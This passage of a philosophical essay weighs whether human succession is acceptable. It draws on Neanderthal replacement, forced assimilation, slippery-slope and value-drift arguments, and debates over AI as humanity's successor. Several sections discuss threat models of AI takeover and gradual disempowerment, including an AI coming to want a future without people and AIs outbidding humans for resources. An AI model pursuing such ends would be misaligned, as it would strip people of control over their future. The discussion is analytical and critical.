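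### The proposed treaty

Governments could instead protect people who decline by banning the alterations for everyone. In 2002 the health law scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic alterations. Countries that joined would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo. The scholars feared that posthumans would regard ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might attack first to protect themselves. They concluded that experiments that could alter the species were potential weapons of mass destruction.

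Bostrom replied that two species were unlikely. He expected a continuum, with many people slightly enhanced and some greatly, so there would be no clear sides to fight a war. He added that the tallest 90% of people could already band together and enslave the shortest 10%, yet they don't. The continuum argument works well for genetic changes but less well for uploading, which a person either does or doesn't do. The comparison with height is weaker, because tall people don't run a separate economy that has no use for short ones. Another critic, Elizabeth Fenton, objected in 2008 that Annas appealed to human rights without showing that enhancement would violate any.

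The treaty also wouldn't cover implants or uploads, so it would leave out most of the routes to a divided humanity. It would be hard to enforce, too. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court sent him to prison only after they were born. An imperfect ban could still be useful, because a few illegal births would not cause speciation, which would take many generations of widespread editing.

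### Which group would continue humanity

If some people changed and others didn't, both groups might continue humanity as separate branches. They would on the capacities view, provided both could reason and respond to moral reasons. They would also on a biological view of descent if the changed group were enhanced people who still had children, but not if the changed group were uploads.

Fukuyama and Finneron-Burns would say that only the unchanged group continued humanity once the others had lost human nature or human bodies. Sandberg's holdouts make this claim when they call themselves the "real humans". The uploads might also claim to have continued humanity, because they had kept the universities, courts and languages going. No outside authority could decide between them, and by Parfit's reasoning nothing important would depend on the answer.

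The changed group could also be the only one to continue humanity, though this is harder to imagine. Suppose posthumans kept legacy humans as pets and bred them to be docile, until they could no longer reason or speak. The legacy humans would then be in the same condition as the victims of the Stupid Virus, and anything left of humanity would be in their keepers. If the keepers had also lost the capacity for consciousness, neither group would continue humanity, even though *Homo sapiens* had never died out and the posthumans were still working.

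Even enthusiasts have a reason to want some people to decline uploading, because uploads might feel nothing. If everyone uploaded and this turned out to be true, nobody would ever find out. Humanity would survive the mistake if a few million free and ordinary people were left.

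## What Neanderthals and assimilated peoples show about replacement

If some people change and others choose not to, two kinds of human being may share the world, as has happened before. *Homo sapiens* lived at the same time as Neanderthals and several other relatives, all of whom are now gone. In recorded history, many peoples have disappeared into larger ones. These cases are the closest thing we have to evidence about how succession happens, and most readers already have opinions about which of them were wrong.

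### The humans before us

The nearest precedent for slow enhancement is the evolution of our own species. *Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago, with a brain roughly two-thirds the size of ours. *Homo sapiens* emerged somewhere among the populations that followed, but so gradually that every baby belonged to the same species as its mother. Biologists set the boundary between species by convention, and nobody alive at the time could have noticed crossing it.

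The fossils fit a gradual change but not a single line of descent. Skulls about 300,000 years old from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco have faces much like ours but long, low braincases, so the modern features did not all appear together. Around the same time, *Homo naledi*, probably a side branch, lived in southern Africa with a brain less than half the size of ours.

Genetic evidence now makes it seem likely that our ancestors split into separate populations that later mixed again. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, conclude that everyone alive descends from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and rejoined about 300,000 years ago. One contributed roughly 80% of our ancestry and the other 20%. *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* also considers models with two or more ancestral populations,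 some of which kept exchanging migrants. These histories are reconstructed from the DNA of living people, and different assumptions give different results.

This matters to anyone who thinks of humanity as a line of descent. If Cousins and colleagues are right, the two populations lived apart for more than a million years before merging, and it would be pointless to ask which was the real ancestor of humanity. A division between enhanced people and people who decline enhancement might also be temporary, if the two groups could still have children together.

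Hardly anyone thinks of the end of *Homo erectus* as a tragedy. Parents raised children who took their place, and each generation presumably taught the next. Whatever was distinctive about their lives disappeared too slowly for anyone to miss it. The process was probably less gentle than it now seems, because natural selection works through some individuals dying young or childless, and some groups may well have driven out others. Slow enhancement could avoid this harm, since clinics would change the children of everyone who took part.

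### What is left of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Their relatives the Denisovans, known mostly from DNA and a few bones, lived farther east. Both had children with *Homo sapiens*. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) dates the interbreeding that gave all non-Africans their shared Neanderthal ancestry to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (2024), which draws on more than 300 ancient and modern genomes, attributes nearly all of that ancestry to one long period of interbreeding between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

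People whose ancestors lived outside sub-Saharan Africa get about 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Many Africans have a little too, probably because some people later migrated back to Africa. Denisovan DNA is most common in the Pacific. *Refining models of archaic admixture in Eurasia with ArchaicSeeker 2.0* found that Denisovan DNA covered almost ten times as much of the genome in Papuans as in Europeans.

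Far more than 2% of the Neanderthal genome survives, because different people carry different pieces. The University of Washington's *Neanderthal lineages excavated from modern human genomes* (2014) put the surviving share at more than 20%, based on 665 people. The latest figure is higher but less certain. In *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* (2025), Chen, Velazquez-Arcelay and Capra compared 12 maps of Neanderthal DNA in living people. About 77% of the human genome appears as Neanderthal in at least one map, but most of the maps agree on only around half of those regions. That suggests a well-supported share of perhaps 40%.

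Natural selection removed much of the rest of the Neanderthal DNA, most of it early. Neanderthals had lived in small populations, where harmful mutations build up more easily. Some long stretches of the genome, called "deserts", contain almost no Neanderthal DNA in anyone. Chen and colleagues found eight that appear in each of five earlier studies. One includes ROBO1, a gene involved in brain development and language, and at least three of the studies also found deserts around FOXP2, another gene linked to language. The deserts suggest that the Neanderthal versions of something in these regions did badly in people who were mostly *Homo sapiens*, but they don't show that Neanderthals couldn't talk. Other variants lasted, including some that affect immunity, skin color and metabolism, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Unraveling Human History* (2024).

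Living people have almost no Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome, and this gap seems to have a social cause. Platt and Tishkoff (2026), in *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation*, argue that most mixed couples consisted of a Neanderthal man and a *Homo sapiens* woman. Women carry two X chromosomes and men one, so such couples would have passed fewer Neanderthal X chromosomes into our ancestry. Their evidence comes from much earlier interbreeding, about 250,000 years ago, which left some of our lineage's DNA in Neanderthals. Neanderthals had more of this DNA on the X chromosome than elsewhere, mainly in stretches with no known function. If the two kinds of X chromosome had been incompatible, selection should have removed ours from Neanderthals too. The DNA doesn't show whether the partners were willing.

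Neanderthals have billions of living descendants, but nobody knows of a word, story or custom that came from them. Part of their line continued through birth, but as far as anyone can tell, nothing they taught has been passed down.

### A little dilution each generation

One explanation of how Neanderthals disappeared is that *Homo sapiens* absorbed them, and simple arithmetic shows how thoroughly absorption could work. Suppose newcomers replace 1% of a group's ancestry in each generation. If *m* is the share replaced, here 0.01, then after *n* generations

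original ancestry left = (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

| Generations | Years, at 25 per generation | Original ancestry left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 90% |
| 69 | 1,725 | 50% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 37% |
| 300 | 7,500 | 5% |
| 500 | 12,500 | 0.7% |

After 300 generations, only about 5% of the original people's ancestry remains, though no generation differed much from the one before. No individual was the last of the original people, because their remaining ancestry is spread through the whole group.

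The table doesn't show whether the group itself has survived. Modern Hungarians have mostly non-Magyar ancestry, but they speak a language that Magyar conquerors brought to central Europe in the ninth century. A group may continue with hardly any of its original ancestry if each wave of newcomers learns its language and joins in its customs, but it may disappear just as gradually if everyone adopts the newcomers' customs instead.

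In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) use the same formula, with waves of migrants in place of generations. They calculate that *Homo sapiens* DNA could have almost completely replaced Neanderthal DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years if each wave made up between 0.8% and 8% of the group it joined. The model works without giving either kind of human an advantage, as long as *Homo sapiens* are much more numerous and keep arriving.

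### Absorption, competition or chance

The best recent evidence counts against this model, at least in northwestern Europe. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) covers Neanderthals from Belgium and France who lived shortly before Neanderthals disappeared, when *Homo sapiens* was already in the region. If newcomers had replaced 1% of their ancestry per generation for only 50 generations, these Neanderthals would have been about 40% *Homo sapiens*. None of the 16 with suitable DNA had any recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. By contrast, all 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old include Neanderthal DNA, and four of these people had a Neanderthal ancestor within about the previous ten generations.

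Amadei and colleagues allow that some isolated Neanderthal groups may have escaped the mixing, but this becomes less convincing with each Neanderthal found without *Homo sapiens* ancestry. A more likely possibility is that absorption went the other way, with mixed couples' children mostly growing up in *Homo sapiens* groups. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues list this among several explanations.

The 2% figure can't show how many Neanderthals joined. If everyone had equally many children, 5,000 Neanderthals merging with 245,000 *Homo sapiens* would have descendants who averaged 2% Neanderthal ancestry, and so would a band of 1,000 that included 20 Neanderthals. In the first case a whole people might have married into another, while in the second nearly all Neanderthals could have died without leaving any descendants among us.

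The traditional explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted them, perhaps by hunting better, eating a wider range of foods or keeping up larger social networks. But the 2014 review *Neandertal Demise* found no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals were inferior enough for this to explain their disappearance. Some advantages leave no archaeological trace, so competition remains possible, but it needs better evidence than the fact that only *Homo sapiens* survived.

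Neanderthals may simply have been unlucky. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* assumes that they and *Homo sapiens* were equally capable. Small bands die out now and then for all sorts of reasons, and a neighboring band takes over the territory. Neanderthals had no large population elsewhere to supply new bands, whereas *Homo sapiens* bands kept coming from Africa, so over thousands of years *Homo sapiens* would probably have taken over every territory.

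Researchers have also blamed the Neanderthals' extinction on inbreeding, changes in climate and diseases that the newcomers brought. Inbreeding now looks less likely, because Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found little sign of recent mating between close relatives among Neanderthals in Belgium, and no increase in harmful mutations over time. One of the researchers, Benjamin Peter, says in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) that this population "does not seem to be dying out". This is a warning for people who decline radical change, since a healthy population can still disappear within a few thousand years of a rival's arrival.

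The explanation may differ from place to place. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is closer to the DNA of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to that of Neanderthals from Belgium, so some Neanderthal groups have descendants today and others may have none. *Homo sapiens* populations could also die out. Sümer and colleagues describe an early one in Germany and the Czech lands, numbering only about 300, that left no trace in later people's DNA.

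The moral verdict depends heavily on which explanation is right, but a DNA sample could look much the same under either one. Few people would think anyone had been wronged if families mixed willingly. But if newcomers drove Neanderthals off the best hunting grounds and Neanderthal children starved, it was a catastrophe for the Neanderthals, whatever came later.

### Absorption by choice and by force

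In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France, and roughly 50,000 French Protestants, known as Huguenots, eventually settled in England. They had been driven from home, but nobody in England forced them to stop being French. Around 1700, London had more than twenty French churches. The refugees' children learned English, married their neighbors and often joined English congregations, and within a few generations most of the French churches had closed. Some families anglicized their names. The French-speaking community disappeared, yet its descendants tend to mention their Huguenot ancestors with pride, and few people consider its end an injustice.

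The Canadian government tried to force Indigenous peoples to disappear in a similar way. From the 1880s it funded boarding schools, run mostly by churches, that took in at least 150,000 Indigenous children over more than a century. Officials removed many from their parents, and teachers punished them for speaking their own languages. Thousands died there. In 1920 Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge, said he wanted to continue until every Indian in Canada had been "absorbed into the body politic". In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the policy cultural genocide.

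Scott wanted a population to stop being a separate people, which is roughly what happened to the Huguenots in England. People judge the two cases so differently because of how each change came about. They could judge two worlds of uploads differently for the same reason, even if the worlds were alike in every detail. If people in one had uploaded when they felt ready, and officials in the other had taken children from their parents to be scanned, those officials would have committed a terrible wrong even if humanity had survived equally well in both worlds.

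Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who invented the word "genocide", meant it to cover more than killing. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) he described a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, including its language, religion, institutions and livelihood. He wrote that the oppressor first destroys the group's way of life and then imposes its own. In Luxembourg, the German occupiers made people replace their non-German first names with German ones. The United Nations left most of this cultural part out of the Genocide Convention of 1948, but kept the forcible transfer of a group's children to another group among the acts that can constitute genocide.

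Lemkin's idea explains how someone could destroy a people even if all its members lived to old age. It would apply to a government that tried to end the communities of people who refuse implants by forcing implants on their children. It fits less well when nobody intends the destruction. If people get implants one by one to keep up with their rivals, a way of life may vanish just as completely, but calling that loss genocide would blur the difference between a market with bad results and a crime.

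### The Crow after the buffalo

A people can also lose its way of life and survive. The philosopher Jonathan Lear examines one example in *Radical Hope* (2006). Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, told a biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". Yet afterward he farmed and traveled to Washington to defend Crow land.

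Lear suggests taking the remark almost literally. A Crow warrior won honor by striking an armed enemy with a stick, or by planting the stick in the ground and refusing to retreat past it. Once the tribe lived on a reservation and the wars between tribes had stopped, nobody could do these things, or even fail to do them. People still cooked, but cooking no longer had the meaning it once had as part of getting a family ready for hunting or battle. Along with their customs, the Crow had lost the standards by which they judged a life, because those standards no longer applied to anything.

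As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest but one. That tree was the home of the chickadee, a bird that listens and learns from others. The elders took this to mean that the Crow would survive if they also listened and learned. Lear calls the resulting attitude "radical hope", a trust that something good will come even though those who hope for it don't yet have the concepts to describe it. The Crow kept part of their land in Montana, where many still live, and they think of themselves as the same people.

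Lear's account gives good reason to think that humanity can survive even if its present way of life becomes impossible. Uploads with reliable backups, for example, might have little use for courage in the face of death, but they could find other things to be brave about. But the account supports hope only where there are still people to hope. The Crow still had children, relatives and some of their land. If separate AIs replaced humans, the people would be gone, and any new way of life would belong to the AIs.

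Radical hope also does not justify causing the collapse. The Crow's resilience did not excuse the officials who had taken most of their territory. Plenty Coups made the best of a disaster he could not prevent, whereas people today can still decide whether to build their successors.

### Judging as the descendants of the winners

Only descendants of the winners can say that *Homo sapiens* replacing the Neanderthals turned out well. This weakens the argument from that case that posthumans or AIs might replace us with equally good results. If Neanderthals had outlasted *Homo sapiens*, their philosophers might now be saying that our replacement turned out well.

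It is also hard to know what was lost when Neanderthals disappeared. We can admire the cave paintings that modern humans made at Lascaux, but nobody knows what Neanderthals would have made in another 40,000 years. Until recently, many scholars assumed that Neanderthals died out because they were stupid, judging them by standards that modern humans had set. *Neandertal Demise* treats this assumption as part of a "modern human superiority complex".

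Our bias makes our satisfaction with the Neanderthals' disappearance very weak evidence that it was good, though it does not prove that it was bad. A person whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be glad to be alive without approving of the war that sent them there. Likewise, we can be glad that we exist and still think that the Neanderthals had every reason to resist. A better test is whether anyone could have justified the change to the people who stood to lose by it. The Huguenots who joined English churches did so willingly, but nothing Scott could have offered a Cree mother would have justified taking her son. This test leaves open whether a long series of changes that people did agree to is any better.

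The precedents are also a poor guide to what machines would inherit. Neanderthals passed on DNA by having children, and each generation shuffled it and broke it into smaller pieces. Some of that DNA survives today, but their stories do not. By contrast, an upload would inherit memories but no genes, and an AI, which learns mainly from text, pictures and recordings, could reproduce thousands of human stories without having a human ancestor.

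Training a machine on human culture would also leave gaps. Most languages ever spoken were never written down, so a machine that learned from the world's text would inherit a vast amount from English and almost nothing from them. The gaps would not show that what was missing had been worth less. Similarly, the scarcity of Neanderthal DNA on our X chromosomes seems to reflect who had children with whom rather than the worth of what was lost.

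## Whether gradual change makes succession more acceptable

Many people feel as calm about slow enhancement as they do about the end of *Homo erectus*. Nina Panickssery states a rule that fits this feeling in her 2025 forum post *Why I am not a successionist*. She prefers her own kind, so she would not sterilize her relatives to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she opposes replacing humanity with AI. But she accepts an extremely gradual improvement of humanity if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next, so that there is no moment when one kind replaces another.

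She compares two stories about chimpanzees. In the first, they slowly evolve into humans (the two species actually share an ancestor, but this doesn't affect her point). In the second, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become intelligent and morally good. The llamas then peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She finds only the first acceptable.

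Most readers will probably find it more acceptable for apes to evolve into a different species than for intelligent llamas to replace chimps. Slowness can't be the reason, because the llamas might have taken just as many millions of years to become intelligent. The apes' approval can't be the reason either, since no ape ever considered what its distant descendants would be like. The difference seems to be that the llamas are not descended from the chimps and stopped them from having more children.

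For Panickssery, gradual change need not take many years. She thinks it might be fine for a computer to simulate her family and all their descendants at enormous speed, provided that everyone in the simulation lived a full and equally real life. She values her children for themselves, not only as a step toward grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but leans toward yes if she could reflect on each edit and endorse it. The strongest version of the intuition in favor of gradual change is therefore that change should happen over many lives, each of which matters, and that the people living them should have a say in what comes next.

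### What slowness can bring

People who prefer gradual change usually hope it will bring several benefits, but a slow pace doesn't guarantee them and isn't required for any of them.

| Benefit | A sudden change that has it | A slow change that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is killed | A harmless drug improves everyone's memory overnight | A government executes a few hundred people a year for refusing implants |
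| People consent | Everyone has twenty years to decide, and the volunteers all change on the same day | Parents edit each new generation, and no child has a say |
| People can notice and undo mistakes | Everyone gets an implant in the same week and can switch it off | An edit that dulls curiosity spreads over 500 years, until few people care enough to investigate |
| Attachments can adapt | A couple wake up in new bodies and are used to them within a year | In every generation, children find their parents too slow to talk to |
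| Each generation raises the next | Parents who changed overnight go on bringing up their children | Machines raise every generation and tell it nothing about the last |

Going slowly makes some of these benefits more likely. If clinics give a new edit to 1% of babies and it turns out to cause heart failure at 30, doctors can warn everyone else. If every baby gets the edit in the first year, a whole generation is in danger before anyone knows. This is the strongest practical argument for going slowly, but it depends on someone watching for harm. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so a long decline looked like a series of small ones. Parents who compared their children only with themselves could miss a long decline in the same way.

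Time to adapt is a more doubtful benefit of gradual change. A man whose wife has dementia may adjust to each small decline, which makes his life easier, but she loses as much as she would have if it had all happened in a week. Getting used to each stage of a change shows that people can bear it, but they may still have lost something important.

Some changes are safer when they are quick. Sweden switched traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single morning in 1967, after years of preparation, and a gradual switch would have killed people. Careful thought takes time, but people can take that time before a sudden change as well as during a slow one.

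### How small steps add up

Making each change small doesn't settle whether the whole succession is acceptable. Someone might argue that if one small edit is acceptable, and one more never makes the difference, then a million are acceptable too. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for the heap of sand in the classic example. But the same reasoning works backward. If the millionth stage is unacceptable and no single edit can make the difference, then the first edit was unacceptable too. Because the reasoning leads to both conclusions, it supports neither. As with Parfit's spectrum, the two ends can differ greatly even though no sharp line divides them.

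In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which someone makes a series of reasonable choices and ends up in agony. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so turning it up always seems worthwhile. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return the money to go back to zero. His dislike of pain hasn't changed along the way. His mistake was to compare each setting only with the one before. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

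In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), each step also changes what the person wants. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he might take a million for a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Suppose he plans to stop at 95% of his original reluctance. Once he gets there, he is slightly less pacifist and is comfortable going down to 90%. If his limit keeps moving this way, he ends up a murderer.

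Alexander's solution, like Quinn's, is to commit to a limit beforehand. He suggests choosing a point that stands out, as midnight does for someone who keeps promising to stop playing a computer game in ten minutes. Humanity could, for example, agree never to edit out compassion. But no one outside humanity could enforce that agreement, as a friend could hold Gandhi to his promise, and later generations who cared less about compassion could repeal it.

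None of this shows that a first enhancement would lead to a last one. Hugh LaFollette's *Living on a Slippery Slope* warns that slippery slope arguments tend to be vague and that people are easily swayed by them. Anyone who makes one should explain how each step causes the next. The explanation is clear for Gandhi's pills because each pill weakens his resistance to taking another. A gene that prevents malaria would not weaken resistance to further enhancement, but an edit that made people more obedient might, and so might an implant that affected its user's opinion of implants.

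### When approval does not carry over

Panickssery's rule requires each generation to endorse the next, but a chain of such endorsements can lead to values the first generation would reject. Suppose that a single number can measure the distance between two generations' values, that each generation approves of values up to a distance of 1 from its own, and that values move 0.9 in the same direction every generation. Every generation then approves of its children's values, but the first would reject its grandchildren's, at a distance of 1.8. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the distance is 9. Values that far away might belong to people who don't care whether their friends live or die, even though each generation cared only a little less than its parents.

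Values might not keep moving in one direction. If each step of 0.9 went in a random direction, the typical distance after *n* generations would be about 0.9 × √*n*. Or something might pull values back, so that each generation kept only half the accumulated distance and then added 0.9.

| Generations | Steady drift | Random drift (typical) | Drift with a pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
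| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 1.8 |

Every generation in the table approves of its children, so their approval reveals nothing about which column they are in.

One remedy would be to give living grandparents a say too. They would block any steady drift faster than 0.5 per generation, but the distance could still reach 10 after twenty generations. The first generation could instead forbid any later generation from going beyond a distance of 1. That would keep later generations close to the first generation's values, including its mistaken ones.

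A change of values is much easier to defend if the people at the start could have come to accept it by learning what their descendants knew. A reader's comment on the forum post *Value Deathism* gives the example of lending money at interest, which many of our ancestors condemned. The commenter thinks those ancestors would change their minds if they could see how loans work in a modern economy. If so, the change was a kind of learning, and measuring only how far values have moved exaggerates the disagreement. Gandhi's pills, by contrast, give him no new reason to think that murder is acceptable.

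This test is hard to apply to large changes. One reader of Panickssery's post says they spent months in 2010 fighting personal changes that they fully endorsed by 2025. They expect more such changes, so they doubt Sandberg's picture of a future in which "we all endorse every step along the way". Their experience is a fair reason not to rule out a change just because we oppose it now. But approval in hindsight is too weak a test, since the murderer at the end of Alexander's story would also be content.

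People might also endorse their successors for poor reasons. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, from October 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that ideas presenting humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable may spread because they relieve this pain. If Kulveit is right, the popularity of these ideas would be weak evidence that people had thought them through, though the ideas could still be true.

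### Hanson's challenge

Robin Hanson argues that people who accept slow change among humans have no good reason to object to AI in particular. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behavior of that person and their descendants, and he thinks that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Engineers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as friendship, laughter and respect for law, which the AIs will pass on to the AIs they help to build. This stretches the word "descendant" as far as Roden's wide descent does. Villagers converted by a missionary take on a great deal of the missionary's culture, but that doesn't make them the missionary's descendants.

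*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want once it is far more powerful than it was in training, and that it will probably want a future with no people in it. Hanson replies that value drift is not a special problem with AI, because the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including biological ones. He doesn't conclude that the future will be worthless, because he expects joy to be common and thinks that a mind's past offers some guide to what it will want.

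Hanson has also debated this with Katja Grace, an AI researcher. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases him as asking whether people who fear AI are worried about the speed of change or the kind of change.

Hanson responds to the concern about speed by arguing that human culture changes quickly too, and that how much the creatures involved experience should matter, not how many years pass. This is partly right, but uploads could think so much faster than biological humans that a change might feel gradual to them and sudden to everyone else.

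On the question of kind, Ben Garfinkel, who has written about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that human biology strongly favors certain values, and that AIs need not share this bias. Human values would then follow the pattern in the last column of the table. There is good evidence for this. Attitudes to slavery, charging interest and religion have changed enormously, but modern readers easily understand why Gilgamesh, the hero of a Mesopotamian poem about 4,000 years old, grieves for his dead friend. No known society has done without friendship or love for children, although Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far culture can change people.

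This reply holds only for people whose biology stays roughly as it is. Radical enhancement could alter the emotions that have kept human values within bounds, and those values might then drift as far as an AI's, even if the enhancement were slow. Garfinkel's point therefore separates unenhanced humans from both AI and radically enhanced humans, and Hanson is right that anyone who worries about drift should also worry about some biological descendants.

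Another reply, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence*, is that human generations disagree with their ancestors but don't usually have both the power and the desire to exterminate them. This is a good reason to fear a hostile AI more than our grandchildren, but it doesn't apply to the test case of separate AIs, which harm nobody.

One can also consistently object to drift in both humans and AIs. In *Value Deathism*, Vladimir Nesov argues that people notice sudden changes of value but excuse gradual ones as normal, although the final result may be equally bad. He compares this with persuading oneself that death is good because it seems unavoidable. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* adds that earlier humans would not have endorsed later drift either, and that an advanced society without AI might drift just as far. But preventing all drift would require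 enormous control over future people. Someone who objected only to changes that were not a kind of learning could accept much less control.

Hanson's argument works against people who care only about which values prevail, so it does not challenge Panickssery's preference for her own kind. People who also care about kinship can accept descendants with strange values and still object to AIs with familiar ones. For example, a father whose daughter rejects his religion is usually still glad that she exists, and he would not swap her for a stranger who shared his beliefs.

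### Losing influence without a decisive step

People could also keep all their values but gradually lose the power to act on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. A government that mistreats everyone loses taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on customers who earn wages. If AI did nearly all the work, these pressures would weaken. The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

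People could lose power through decisions that may each be sensible, without any AI plotting against them. A company replaces its buyers with an AI because the AI gets better prices, and a ministry lets an AI draft its regulations because the drafts are clearer. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

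People might notice a gradual change and still be unable to stop it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the citizens depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying more on politics. Meanwhile, the companies can spend part of their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

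Garfinkel doubts that humanity has control over its future that it could lose. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting, or that states and slavery would follow. This is a good objection to the idea that people used to control the course of history and are about to stop. But he also notes that people in the film *The Matrix*, who live in a simulation run by machines, have much less control over their own lives than hunter-gatherers did, even if neither group controls the distant future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) more usefully defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals. Although nobody planned the shift to farming, farmers could still overthrow a king centuries later because he needed them.

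Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to scenarios in which a society slides gradually toward disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they think is coming by organizing, forming alliances, and sometimes reversing a trend. He expects conflict over AI to make a smooth decline unlikely, and thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause an abrupt social break. There is historical precedent for such conflict, but opposition doesn't always win. Slow change gives opponents time to organize but also lets everyone else become dependent on the new systems.

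*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably shared their aims might govern better. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerged. Both points are reasonable as long as people can take the decisions back. A family may do well to let an adviser manage its savings, but would be foolish to give up the right to dismiss her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. People could lose that ability without anyone noticing, because the AIs might keep following human instructions for years afterward.

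### The four test cases

Slow succession is therefore morally different from sudden succession mostly because slowness can help to prevent death and coercion, give people time to understand and accept where the change is leading, and let each generation help to form the next. Keeping the ability to stop matters at least as much, because no generation can foresee every result of what it approves. A slow change without any of these protections is no better than a sudden one, and may be worse if fewer people notice it.

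With slow enhancement, parents can still raise the children, and if clinics keep good records, people can compare themselves with much earlier generations as well as with their parents. A large difference between the first generation and the last is not enough to condemn the change, since we also differ greatly from *Homo erectus*. But if each generation were slightly more docile than the one before, the result would be as bad if it took 5,000 years as if it took 50, and the most docile generation would be the least likely to object.

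People who merge with AI within a lifetime go through the whole change themselves, so they can remember what they were like at the start. That is an advantage over a change spread across generations, but only if the AI doesn't alter how they judge their memories. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, warns that teams of people and AIs might outcompete people working alone, even while expressing values that those people would not. A merger would be much easier to defend if everyone could disconnect for a month each year and decide again whether to continue. Once disconnecting meant losing one's job or most of one's memories, few people would really be free to refuse the next step.

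If scanning kills people, it would kill every volunteer even if uploading were spread over ten generations. A gradual transition would still be much better for humanity than uploading everyone within a year, because billions of people would remain biological while scientists studied the early uploads, and people could stop uploading if the results were bad. But the extra time would be useful only if researchers found a better test of consciousness than an upload's own report.

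In the case of separate AIs, succession is already fairly slow, because nobody dies early and the last people might live for a century after the last birth. For about 45 of those years, some women would still be young enough to have children, so people could change their minds without any new technology. If nobody did, then unless people had brought the AIs up as their own, the AIs would still not be humanity's children, just as the llamas were not the chimps' children.
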